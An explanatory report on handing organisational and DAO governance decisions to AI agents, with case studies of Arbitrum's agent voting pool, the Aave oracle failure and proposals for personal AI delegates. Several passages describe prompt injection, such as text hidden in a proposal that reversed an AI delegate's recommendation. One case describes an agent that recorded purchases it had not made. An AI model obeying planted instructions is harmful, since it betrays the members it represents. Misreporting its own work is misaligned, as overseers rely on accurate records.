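# Delegating organisational decisions to AI agents and learning from the results

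## What it means for AI agents to run an organisation

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal. Some organisations now give agents work that managers, committees or voting members used to do, such as choosing suppliers, setting prices, hiring staff and voting on how to spend a common fund. The phrase "run by AI" covers very different arrangements. In some, an agent drafts a recommendation that a person can ignore. In others it spends money itself, and in a few it rewrites the rules it works under.

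### How an AI agent acts

An AI agent combines a model, which takes in text and produces text, with ordinary software that turns the model's text into action. In each round, the software gives the model its instructions (what the job is and what is off limits), some stored notes from earlier rounds (the agent's memory), and any new information, such as a supplier's reply. The model produces a next step, often a request to use a tool. A tool is any function the software will run at the model's request, such as looking up stock, sending an email or paying an invoice. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and starts the next round.

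Larger set-ups combine several agents. Andon Labs, a company that builds AI-run businesses, puts a lead agent over sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics.

Agents can fail because of ordinary problems with memory and tools. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which an Andon Labs agent bought supplies for about 25 journalists. When it had dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some purchases it had not made, so any later step that relied on those records started from false information. At Skyfall AI, a start-up whose agents run small online businesses, two agents kept passing the same website update back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), one of them lacked the access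 to make the change. Missing access can also be a safeguard, since an agent with no means of paying cannot pay, whatever its instructions are.

### How a DAO decides

Much of the evidence on AI agents in governance comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), partly because so many of their votes are public. A DAO is an organisation whose members vote with tokens and whose funds and rules are held in programs, called smart contracts, on a blockchain. A blockchain is a database shared by a network of computers, which run the smart contracts as written. Each entry is linked to the ones before it, so nobody can change an old record unnoticed. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* that even the permanence of these records depends on people. After a hacker drained a fund called The DAO in 2016, most of the Ethereum community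 agreed to undo the theft, while a minority carried on with the old record.

Tokens are units that a smart contract keeps count of and that people can usually buy and sell. A governance token also carries votes, commonly one per token. Another smart contract, the governance contract, sets who may vote and with what weight, and the token holders can amend that contract too. According to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), the main difference between a DAO and an ordinary company is that a DAO puts its decisions to a vote of all the token holders instead of recruiting managers and trusting them to decide.

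Suppose a holder wants the DAO to pay for a security check of its software. She first argues for it on the DAO's forum, where there may be an informal poll. She then submits a formal proposal, which in many DAOs requires a minimum holding or a sponsor. Holders vote directly or through a delegate, a representative to whom they have assigned their voting power. The proposal passes if enough voting power takes part (the quorum) and enough of it is in favour. Many DAOs then hold the approved payment in a queue for a fixed time, so that people can check that the code matches the proposal. After that, a smart contract releases the money without a treasurer's signature, though in some DAOs a small group of keyholders still performs this last step.

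*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) sets out these stages in detail and warns against judging the whole process by any one of them. For example, a forum can be open to everyone even though two or three delegates decide the vote that follows.

### A members' shop

The running example in this report is an invented food shop owned by about 600 households, who elect a committee of seven volunteers. The committee has installed three AI agents. A buying agent orders stock, a pricing agent sets shelf prices, and a marketing agent writes the weekly email and spends a small advertising budget.

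The members are the principals, the people on whose behalf the agents act. The objective is what the members want the agents to bring about, which is good food at prices they can afford, from a shop that will still be open in ten years. Sales records can't measure this directly, so the committee judges the agents by monthly profit. Profit is the score, a measured quantity used in place of the objective. The outcome is whatever happens after a decision, whether or not the decision caused it.

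Social scientists have long studied this kind of relationship as the principal–agent problem, usually in brokers, insurance agents and elected officials. Someone who acts for others has incomplete information and may unintentionally depart from what they want. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that AI agents raise the same problem at a much larger scale. The comparison fits well, but not perfectly. A shop can cut a manager's bonus or give him a bad reference, but neither would have much effect on a pricing program. The committee instead has to change the program's instructions, adjust its access or replace it. The committee also acts on the members' behalf, so their wishes pass through both the committee and the program before they affect a price.

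The three agents mostly make routine operating decisions, such as the price of milk or the size of the bread order. Governance decisions concern the organisation's rules, budget, leadership or direction, such as whether to sell to non-members or how much the marketing agent may spend in a year. An operating decision can easily become a governance decision without anyone noticing. For example, after the trouble with the website update, Skyfall's agents changed their own working rules and added a coordinating agent to settle disagreements, which looks routine but changed who makes decisions.

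Advice also differs from authority. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI voter that only advises. Given the web address of a proposal, it uses four tools to collect the proposal and its votes, the forum discussion, the course of the voting, and movements in the token's price and in the funds deposited with the DAO's software. The model is then prompted to pick the single option that maximises the organisation's long-term growth, and the system returns that option with a written justification. Someone had to choose that goal, and many token holders might have put it differently. If the same program could cast a vote, it would have authority. In practice, advice can become authority without any change to the software. If the pricing agent sends the committee 200 suggestions a week and a tired volunteer approves them all with one click, the agent is in effect setting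 the prices.

### The decision cycle

The committee delegates decisions to its agents in a repeating cycle. It gives each agent an objective and a mandate, which is a written grant of authority that states which decisions the agent may take, within what limits and for how long. The agent makes a decision, and an outcome follows. The committee then works out how much the decision contributed to the outcome. This is called attribution, or credit assignment when several decisions or agents contributed. Finally, the committee revises the mandate, the objective or the agent. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others go well.

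If a mandate lets the pricing agent change any price by up to 5 per cent a week but sets no limit on the total, the agent can raise a price by 63 per cent in ten weekly steps, each within the rules. A better mandate would not fix a badly stated objective. An agent told to raise monthly profit may well do it by making the shop too expensive for the members who most need it. Even with good limits and a good objective, the agent can still decide badly because it relies on wrong information, such as a mistaken record that Tuesday's delivery arrived.

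Outcomes can be hard to see in time. The accounts show profit every month, but members renew only in January. If the prices set in March drive a tenth of them away, the committee learns of it ten months later, even though the accounts were accurate.

Now suppose that profit rises from £4,000 to £6,000 in March. The pricing agent had raised fresh food prices by 5 per cent, but in the same month the buying agent found a cheaper dairy, the marketing agent ran an offer on bread, and the supermarket down the road closed for repairs. The committee can therefore learn very little from the extra £2,000 about the effect of the price rise. It needs an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what profit would have been if prices had stayed the same.

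A committee that gets all of this right can still fail to use what it has learned. It may leave the mandate unchanged until the annual meeting, or rewrite all three agents' instructions in one evening, which makes it impossible to tell which change had which effect. Errors also carry over from one round to the next. If the committee credits the pricing agent for results that came from a supermarket closing, it will probably give the agent more freedom, and the agent's next bad decision will cost more.

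### Why organisations try it

In DAOs the usual reason is that few people vote. On 5 October 2026, Madhwal and colleagues took a snapshot of 54 DAOs that vote on the blockchain. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals came to about 4.3 per cent of all tokens. In a DAO with a million tokens, that would be about 43,000 votes, and 21,501 would be a majority.

The 4.3 per cent figure probably overstates the apathy somewhat, because some tokens cannot be used to vote. Pahari and colleagues found that 28 of the 48 large DAOs they examined kept at least a tenth of their issued tokens in the treasury, and in many DAOs other tokens were still locked for staff or investors. But even if half of all tokens could not be used to vote, the figure would rise only to 8.6 per cent. Capponi and colleagues also found that participation was often well below 10 per cent of eligible members.

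Voting power is also very concentrated. Madhwal and colleagues had data on delegates for 52 DAOs:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of delegated voting power held by the largest delegate (median) | 41.6% |
| Share held by the ten largest delegates (median) | 97.8% |
| DAOs where the largest delegate alone can meet the quorum | 24 of the 38 where this was measurable |
| DAOs where all delegated power together falls short of the quorum | 11 |

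Voters who can meet a quorum on their own may still be unable to pass a proposal, since it may need a majority or more. The data also count blockchain addresses rather than people, so if one person controls several, voting power is more concentrated than the data suggest. Founders and other insiders usually lack the votes to control a DAO by themselves. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which contributors had, on average, enough votes to steer the organisation alone in only 7.54 per cent.

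Few token holders vote because reading proposals takes time and technical knowledge, and one small holder will almost never change a result. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) starts from this problem and notes that delegation only shifts it to the delegates, because somebody still has to pay them to study the proposals. In the paper's mathematical model, a fixed budget limits how accurate a large committee of delegates can become. An AI agent that reads every proposal for a few pence looks like an obvious solution.

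Having AI agents vote for token holders does more to reduce the attention that voting requires than to reduce the concentration of power. A holder with ten tokens who sends an AI agent to vote still has ten votes against the largest delegate's millions, and if thousands of holders assign their votes to one AI service, that service becomes another very large delegate. Some holders also fail to vote for reasons unrelated to attention. Many DAOs make holders register their tokens before they can vote. Pahari and colleagues' sample included 36 such DAOs, and in 32 of them fewer than half of the eligible tokens were registered. They found that registration, token lock-ups and delegation, which DAOs introduced for security or to encourage participation, themselves concentrate voting power.

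Elsewhere the attraction is saving managers' time, which for the members' shop would mean the evenings of seven volunteers. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told an audience of chief operating officers in June 2026 that AI would replace the layers of management beneath them, so their successors might not have many colleagues. He has an interest in promoting such systems, but he also said that agents do best in simple operations such as vending machines, and worse in those that involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

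### What exists in late 2026

*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a review of the field as it stood in spring 2026, lists several closures among companies that built tools for DAO voting. It also mentions that the DAO Arbitrum did not renew its delegation to Event Horizon, a service that voted through AI agents. Lack of income explains many of the closures, so they are weak evidence on whether the agents voted well. The House of Stake, the governance system of the blockchain project NEAR, is still operating and is funded by newly issued tokens. NEAR plans to move from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually to an AI chief executive.

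Andon Labs began with a vending machine in the office of the AI company Anthropic (Project Vend) and now has AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a café in Sweden. Andon Labs says these businesses have no human decision-makers, though people do the physical work. At the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs employs these workers and guarantees their pay.

Skyfall gives a person more control over the three businesses it has bought. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. By Skyfall's own figures, monthly revenue has grown by 127.7 per cent at one business and fallen by about 3 per cent since purchase at another. The third is too new to assess. It is not known how the first business would have done under its old owner.

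Anyone can now try something similar at home. Paperclip is an open-source program that arranges AI agents in an organisation chart with goals, budgets and points where a person must give approval. Ganglani (2026) spent a weekend using it and concluded in *Paperclip AI Review 2026* that a "zero-human" company still needs a human. NanoCorp, which Journal du Net tested in *NanoCorp* (2026), promises a very small business in which an agent handles the website, product, automatic payments and sales emails.

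The law has barely begun to deal with this. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated, is considering an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), written by the head of the company leading the industry side of the project and Delaware's Secretary of State, sets out the terms. A single owner, either a person or another company, would have to keep the business adequately funded. The business would keep a log of its activities, officials could suspend it, and the trial would end after 30 months. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber. Nobody had introduced it as of 19 November, according to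 *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

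## Choosing which decisions to hand over and on what terms

Before an agent starts work, its principals have to work out which decisions suit it and how much authority to give it over each. Both questions are easier to answer for one narrow decision than for a whole job. "Pricing", for example, includes both setting this week's price of milk and deciding whether to charge every household the same, and few members would want a program to make the second decision.

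### Sorting the decisions

Four questions do most of the sorting, and it helps to ask about damage first.

The committee should work out the most that one error could cost, given what the agent's permissions allow and everywhere the agent would repeat the mistake. A volunteer who mistypes the price of milk affects one product, but a program that misreads a tax rule can misprice 900 products overnight. If the members' shop takes £30,000 a week and the agent sets every price 5 per cent too low, the shop loses about £1,500 a week until somebody notices.

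Whether to hand over a decision depends partly on how hard its effects are to undo. A price change can be reversed the next day, but a household that left because of it may not come back.

One consideration in handing over a decision is how often it recurs. The shop orders bread more than 300 times a year, so the committee can build up a long record of how well the agent does it, whereas a decision that comes up once in ten years leaves no record to learn from.

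Whether to hand over a decision depends partly on how soon and how clearly its results show. A bakery can count its unsold loaves the same evening, but the effects of a new wholesaler emerge over months, mixed up with the effects of everything else that changed.

If an error would do serious or permanent harm, people should keep the decision, whatever the other answers are, and use the agent for advice at most. If errors would do little harm and be easy to undo, the choice depends on the last two questions. An agent can make frequent decisions that have quick, clear results. For the rest, it should only make recommendations until the committee has enough of them to judge how well it does.

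| Decision | How often | When results show | Undoing it | Cost of one error | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread order | Daily | Same evening | Change tomorrow's order | £108, if the cap is 120 loaves at 90p | Agent, up to the cap |
| Price of milk | Weekly | Sales in a week, lost members in January | Easy for the price, hard for the members | About £48 a week, for 6p on 800 litres | Agent, within weekly and yearly limits |
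| Two-year wholesale contract | Every two years | Over many months | Pay a penalty | Up to £60,000 of committed spending | Committee, with the agent's advice |
| Selling to non-members | Perhaps once | Over years | Very hard once the shop relies on the trade | Possibly the shop's purpose | Members' vote |

Each weekly change to milk is as harmless as one to bread, but one of the effects stays hidden until members renew, so the agent needs a yearly limit as well as a weekly one. The committee should also repeat the exercise from time to time, because small decisions can add up to a large one. For example, if the buying agent places 40 consecutive small orders with one wholesaler and the others stop calling, the shop has in practice committed itself to the contract in the third row.

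### Four levels of authority

At the lowest level, an agent advises and a person decides. At the next, it votes alongside people. Above that, it acts alone within fixed limits, as the buying agent does with bread. At the highest level, it can change the rules, including who makes decisions and what the limits are.

The amount of money or votes an agent controls matters as much as its level of authority, and is usually easier to adjust. An agent that votes with a tenth of a DAO's active tokens can do far more harm than one that spends up to £50 a day without asking.

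Decisions to change an agent's rules should be treated separately from its other decisions, even when the changes look minor. The agent's mandate should never include permission to alter the mandate, because a spending limit that the agent can raise doesn't limit its spending.

### What a mandate must contain

A usable mandate has five parts, shown here as the committee might write them for the pricing agent:

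- Scope: the agent sets shelf prices for food. It does not set membership fees or decide who may shop.
- Limits: no price moves by more than 5 per cent in a week or 10 per cent in a year.
- Success measure: the committee compares monthly profit, the cost of a standard basket and the number of renewals with figures it wrote down beforehand.
- Expiry date: the agent's access to the price system ends on 31 March unless the committee votes to renew it.
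- Change of scope: only a members' meeting can let the agent do a different job, or do the same job by a substantially different method.

The last item is the easiest to leave out because nobody expects the job to change. Arbitrum is the best-documented example of an organisation that left it out.

### Event Horizon and Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply, and holders of its token, ARB, govern it as a DAO. In September 2024 the DAO delegated 7 million ARB from its treasury to a voting pool run by a start-up, Event Horizon. Anyone who cleared a check against fake accounts could get a free pass to vote in the pool. The pool cast all its ARB with the majority of those who voted, so if 15 people took part, eight could direct the whole block.

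Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) sets out the terms on which a DAO would delegate votes to a pool in order to give a voice to "tens of thousands of small voters". The delegation would last a year and continue only if the DAO voted to renew it. Event Horizon received the voting power but never held the tokens. There were five overseers, one of them from Event Horizon, and any three could turn the pool's vote into an abstention. The DAO could recall all the delegated votes through a poll on Snapshot, an off-chain voting service. Event Horizon also received a grant of 200,000 ARB, part of it for twice-yearly reports on the number of voters.

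The mandate had a purpose, limits and an end date, but it set no target for the pool and named nobody who had to approve a change of method. Event Horizon had proposed targets in its first draft, which asked for 5 million ARB in instalments. Each instalment depended on a date and on meeting three of four benchmarks, one of which was that a tenth of pass holders should vote on an average proposal. By December 2024 there were 610 passes and about 18 voters per proposal, or 3 per cent. Missing that benchmark alone would not have stopped an instalment, but it would have given the DAO an early warning of low turnout.

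Event Horizon's own counts show how participation changed:

| Time | Votes in the pool per proposal |
|---|---|
| Before the delegation | About 7 |
| October 2024 | 15.2 (average of five proposals) |
| December 2024 | About 18 |
| Just before the switch to agents | About 30, during an attack with fake voters |
| Two weeks after the switch | About 150 |
| The pool's vote on its own future, mid-2025 | 218 |

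The early figures come from updates that Event Horizon (2024) posted on the Arbitrum forum. Event Horizon's *The mission*, written about six months into the programme, puts the average for that period slightly lower, at 10 to 15, and reports that the team had expected a few thousand. By then Event Horizon had moved all voting to AI agents. After a user spent under two minutes answering a few questions, the agent voted on every proposal, and the user could preview and overrule its votes. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* puts the later turnout at 80 to 90 votes, below the counts on the forum.

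The figures in the rows before the switch are counts of people and those in the later rows are counts of agents, so the rise is weaker evidence of wider participation than it looks. SEEDGov, one of the DAO's delegates, asked who was behind the 187 active agents when barely 18 people had voted in December.

Event Horizon maintained that its mandate had not changed. It had promised to let more people be heard, and it saw no special value in people casting the votes themselves. It argued that a thousand agents that matched their users' wishes 95 per cent of the time would represent the community better than ten people voting for themselves. That may well be right, but the 95 per cent was an assumption. The team planned to ask users after votes whether the agents had voted as they wished, and also to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. But an agent keeps voting until someone tells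 it to stop, so the team could not tell from continued use whether a user was satisfied or had forgotten the agent existed.

In May 2025 a delegate that had supported the original plan, the research group L2BEAT, asked the DAO to decide. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* called the turn to agents a good approach that nevertheless fell outside what members had approved. It offered three options, and L2BEAT's *Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* records the result of the vote, which ran from 29 May to 5 June:

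| Option | ARB in favour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A: accept the change and keep 7 million ARB | 1.0 million | 0.5% |
| B: accept the change and cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB | 139.1 million | 69.8% |
| C: end the programme | 15.8 million | 7.9% |
| Abstain | 43.5 million | 21.8% |

The main argument for A was about Arbitrum's quorum rather than AI. Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum and was about to vote on lowering it from 5 to 4.5 per cent. One delegate, who at first favoured A, calculated that withdrawing 7 million reliable votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of lowering the quorum. Entropy, a firm that works on Arbitrum's governance, abstained because it wanted to delay the withdrawal by a week, until after the quorum vote. This is a poor reason to leave votes with an agent, although the concern was real. A quorum is supposed to show that enough holders care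 about a proposal, and treasury tokens that vote automatically count towards it without showing that.

Supporters of B wanted the experiment to continue with too few tokens to decide a close vote. Event Horizon backed the proposal, and its own pool cast 189 votes for B, 25 for A and 3 for C. Some delegates thought the cut to 100,000 ARB was too deep and preferred 500,000 or a million. Their objection had merit, because 100,000 ARB spread over 218 votes is about 459 ARB each. That is less than half the roughly 1,000 ARB, then worth about $500, that Event Horizon's original pitch had described as too little for a holder to bother voting.

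The case for C was about procedure. Curia, another delegate, voted to end the programme because it no longer matched the purpose that the DAO had approved. In the replies to L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal*, FranklinDAO objected that A and B both rewarded Event Horizon for drifting from its mandate, and proposed sharing the tokens among active delegates, capped at 500,000 each. Another reply complained that L2BEAT should not have had to hold the programme to account. This seems the strongest of the arguments. Event Horizon had announced the change openly, but nobody had the job of deciding whether it was allowed, so it went unchallenged until a volunteer raised the question. One supporter of B conceded in the *[RFC] Proposal* thread that the DAO had not set clear objectives at the start, which made success or failure hard to judge.

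Arbitrum MSS's *MSS for Arbitrum* confirms that 6.9 million ARB went back to the treasury after the vote. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* invited delegates to help plan a larger programme. Its ideas included agents that debate each other and forecasts of how particular delegates would vote. The replies in *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* were friendly but wary. Several delegates objected to relying on a single supplier. Others worried that hidden instructions in a proposal could manipulate the agents, and asked for a way to audit and overrule them.

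The delegation outlasted its one-year term, which ended in September 2025. *Lessons Learned* treats that date as the end of the delegation and praises the expiry as a working check, but the pool cast 385 votes in an Arbitrum council election that closed on 3 December, according to Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025). The tokens were still in the programme's wallet at the start of April 2026, and Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026) records their return to the treasury between then and the end of June, at least six months late. The June 2025 vote had set a new amount but no new end date, and the expiry depended on somebody remembering to act. A mandate is safer if the agent's access ends automatically.

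### Authority in stages and authority within bounds

Arbitrum gave its agents authority and later reduced it, whereas NEAR, the project behind the House of Stake, planned to increase its agents' authority in steps. NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* set out three products. A dashboard, due in late 2025, would check proposals for clarity, completeness and fit with NEAR's aims. A delegate agent, due in early 2026, would vote on the basis of those checks. A manager agent, due in the second quarter of 2026, would add and remove committee members.

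The foundation released an early version of the dashboard, but it is unclear whether the delegate agent was ever released. NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* does not list the agent among the work for the first half of 2026, though a separate team was responsible for the AI products.

Starting with advice makes sense, because the dashboard can build up a record before its judgments carry voting power. But the roadmap tied each step to a calendar quarter when it could have used a result, such as how often the dashboard agreed with experienced reviewers. One respondent welcomed the dashboard and urged a cap on the delegate agent's voting power. The last step is also larger than the roadmap suggests. The foundation wrote that the manager agent would only decide who makes decisions, not make them, but choosing the decision-makers is a governance decision, and in most organisations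 one of the most important.

Lending services on blockchains instead let automated systems act at once, but only within numerical bounds that a smart contract enforces. On Aave, one of the largest, borrowers deposit one kind of token as security and borrow another. If the security loses too much value, anyone can repay part of the loan and take the security at a discount. This is called liquidation, and it makes an error in a reported price expensive within minutes.

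On 10 March 2026 one of these systems made its first update and caused about $26.6 million of liquidations that should never have happened, according to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026). The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) puts the number of affected accounts at 34. The published reports describe a calculation rather than an AI model, but the failure would have been the same if an AI model had produced the update.

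The token involved, wstETH, slowly gains value against another token, stETH. To stop anyone faking a sudden jump, Aave caps the exchange rate it will accept. The cap is a stored past rate plus an allowance for growth since that rate's date. The automated system updates both the stored rate and its date. As a safeguard, the smart contract lets the stored rate rise by at most 3 per cent every three days.

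Nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year, so it needed to rise by 6.1 per cent, but the safeguard allowed a rise of only 3 per cent. The date had no such limit, and the system set it to seven days earlier, as if the rate had fully caught up. If the old rate was 100, the new one was 103 instead of 106.1, or 2.9 per cent too low. That accounts for nearly all of the 2.85 per cent error that set off the liquidations.

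Each number was within its limit, but the combination was wrong. The members' shop could make the same mistake. Suppose the pricing agent may cut a price by at most 5 per cent, and the shop switches from one-kilo bags of rice to half-kilo bags. The agent makes the full 5 per cent cut, and members pay 95 per cent of the old price for half the rice.

The two firms involved disagree about how much the incident reflects on the design. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* accepts responsibility for the update but calls it a narrow edge case, and points out that the price cap had worked for about two years. LlamaRisk answers that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the fault. It also reports that a different Aave system, meant to raise interest rates when funds ran short, had lowered them under stress in February and stayed below its own stated minimum for more than 125 hours. LlamaRisk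 was asking for the power to co-sign updates, so it had something to gain from a harsh verdict. Still, the fault was predictable from the published limit, and the cap's good record over two years is little evidence that a new system would work on its first day.

Its most useful recommendation, which applies to any mandate, is that before an agent starts, someone independent should ask what would happen if the agent made the most extreme change its limits permit. In this case the limits did not prevent the harm, though they may have reduced it. *Post-Mortem* reports that the incident left Aave with no unpaid loans, but liquidators gained about 499 ether, the currency of Ethereum. Aave recovered 141 ether for the affected users and promised to cover the rest from its treasury.

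### What the law lets a board hand over

A company's directors can delegate a great deal. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company's business runs "by or under the direction of" its board, so officers, staff and software can do the work as long as the directors remain in charge. The same law bars a committee of directors from changing the company's bylaws, which roughly separates acting within limits from changing the rules. Directors must also supervise. Since the Caremark decision of 1996, Delaware courts have expected them to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. English courts similarly held in the Barings case of 1999 that a director who delegates a task must still oversee how it is done.

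An AI agent cannot be a director in Delaware or the United Kingdom. Delaware requires every director to be human. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director, and any others must be legal persons, which a program is not. The members' shop would probably be a co-operative society, and its own rulebook would set out what the committee may delegate.

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state investment fund, announced that an AI system named SKAI had joined its board with a vote. The announcement establishes that the fund gave SKAI a seat, but not that the vote has legal force, which depends on Kazakh company law, or that SKAI has ever changed a decision. If the human directors would have reached the same majority without its vote, SKAI is in effect an adviser.

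More of a chief executive's work can be delegated, because a board can pass most of it to others. Skyfall planned to give its AI nearly all of the work that could be delegated. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), Skyfall announced in July 2026 that it would buy a business for up to $1 million and let its AI control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank account and file the taxes. Skyfall aimed to double revenue within six months and promised to publish its failures as well as its successes. It has since bought three businesses, where the AI has considerably less authority than planned because a human owner still approves the most important decisions.

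## Stating what the agents are to achieve

A mandate limits an agent's authority, but the agent also needs an aim. In an organisation with hundreds of members, somebody has to decide whose aims count. One design gives each member a personal agent that votes as that member would, and the organisation follows the result. Event Horizon's pool at Arbitrum used personal agents. Another design gives the organisation a single agent with a common aim. DAO-AI, the advisory system whose instructions favour long-term growth, is an example.

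A personal agent has to learn what one person wants, whereas an organisation-level agent can't start until the members have agreed on an aim or accepted one that somebody else wrote.

### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued for personal agents in a post on X on 21 February 2026. Rodrigues (2026), in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*, quotes his premise that DAOs face "many thousands of decisions" and that most people lack the time or skill to be expert in even one of the fields involved. Holders can already delegate their votes, but Buterin considers this disempowering because they have little influence after picking a delegate, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*.

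In his design, an AI model learns from its owner's writing, past conversations and stated values, and votes on routine matters by itself. When it is unsure how the owner would vote, or the decision is important, it explains the background and asks the owner. Other tools would summarise what participants agree on before anyone votes, since people who form opinions alone miss what others know. Agents would bet on which proposals the DAO will accept, earning money when they are right, to filter out junk proposals.

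Buterin also wants votes to be secret. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, lets a voter prove she is eligible without revealing who she is or how she voted, so a briber can't check whether she voted as agreed. For confidential matters, Buterin imagines in *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026) an "LLM shadow" of each member that enters a sealed computation, reads the secret files and outputs only a single decision. The households in the members' shop could then settle a pay dispute without seeing the employee's records.

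He rejects the idea of one AI that governs everybody. He wrote that it would make poor decisions while AI is weak and would be "doom-maximizing once AI becomes strong". According to ForkLog, he had made the more practical objection in September 2025 that if one AI hands out funding, applicants will plant instructions telling it to give them all the money. He preferred competing models, with a human jury to check them. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* similarly argues that in democratic government, AI should strengthen individuals rather than automate a central authority.

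Planted instructions threaten personal agents too. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes how text hidden in a proposal reversed the recommendation of a delegate he had built for his own shareholder votes. If 10,000 personal agents run on the same model, one such text could sway most of them, leaving the DAO about as exposed as with a single agent. Buterin himself warned in March that nearly everyone now relies on a few similar models.

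A different objection is that people should vote themselves. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a forum post from a project called BeTrueCore, agrees with Buterin that turnout is low and power is concentrated, but argues that an agent only interprets a person's values, which the person could express directly by voting. In BeTrueCore's design, people cast encrypted votes, nobody sees results until a fixed hour in the evening, and AI agents can read but not act.

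The distinction is sound, but the design fits it badly. Participants would each make seven decisions a day, which uses up the attention Buterin wants to save. Votes would also be weighted by a running assessment of each person's ethical judgment, so the system would still be interpreting people's values. BeTrueCore has not built the design, and presents it as an extra layer for moments that need a human signal. Buterin does not appear to have replied. The closest his own proposal comes to an answer is having the agent ask its owner when it is unsure, which only helps if the agent can tell when it is unsure.

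### How well an agent can stand in for a member

At Stanford, Hall, Fleming and Mayhew tested this on a class of 30 students. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing what their answers were for. A week later, each student spent a class session explaining their views to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The agent then voted on the same ten proposals. *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports that the agents' votes matched the students' votes 62 per cent of the time.

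They compare this with the 50 per cent expected from coin-flipping. An agent that ignored its owner and always voted with the class majority would be a harder comparison, because it would match more than half the students on any proposal that did not split them evenly. Two agents got all ten votes right. One owner had demanded the questions her agent expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his agent to argue with him. Those methods look worth copying, but two successes are too few to show that the methods caused them.

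In a large group, some of the errors cancel out. Suppose 400 of the shop's 600 households favour a change and 200 oppose it. If each agent is right 62 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the expected vote in favour is 400 × 0.62 + 200 × 0.38, or 324, and the change would lose only about once in 40 votes. But if the households are split 330 to 270, the expected vote in favour falls to 307, and the change would lose nearly three times in ten even though most households want it.

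Errors that the agents share don't cancel out. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares AI models that vote as a person would with models that vote in the person's long-term interests. The latter came closer to expert opinion on well-understood topics but showed more of their own bias on controversial ones. The pattern was stronger in larger models, and when the voter was a Republican or had a low income. Members who want an agent to look after their interests should therefore be most careful on the subjects they disagree about most.

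The choice between obeying voters and judging for them is much older than AI. Hall and his colleagues quote Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gives up his judgment to their opinion betrays them. The researchers also found that students often didn't know what they thought about a proposal. Sometimes the agent helped a student put a principle into words, and at other times it seemed to think for them. A personal agent should at least tell its owner which votes are based on something the owner said and which are guesses.

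### When the two designs disagree

Even perfect personal agents can reach a different result from an organisation-level agent. Suppose the shop considers ending its delivery round and using the savings to cut prices. Of its 600 households, 400 walk to the shop and would each save £1 a week, while the other 200 rely on deliveries and would each pay £5 a week more. Personal agents pass the proposal by 400 votes to 200. An agent told to maximise the members' total benefit rejects it, because the 400 households would save £400 a week in total and the other 200 would pay £1,000 more.

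| Effect on the three groups | Personal agents | Total | Agent that maximises the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −5 | Pass | −3 | Rejects |
| −1, −1, +5 | Reject | +3 | Accepts |
| +5, +5, −9 | Pass | +1 | Accepts |

Voting doesn't measure how much each household gains or loses, so a series of votes can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the shop votes on three proposals, each of which gains two groups of households £1 a week and costs the third £5. If a different group loses each time, all three proposals pass by two to one and every group ends up £3 a week worse off.

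The case for voting is that members' gains and losses are hard to measure. Amounts in pounds are easy to add up, but £5 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, and many governance decisions have no price. Members who report their own gains and losses would also learn to exaggerate. If the delivery households can block a proposal by reporting a loss of 5, they can block a better one by reporting 50. Giving each household one vote limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating, and many members would value an equal say whatever the totals were.

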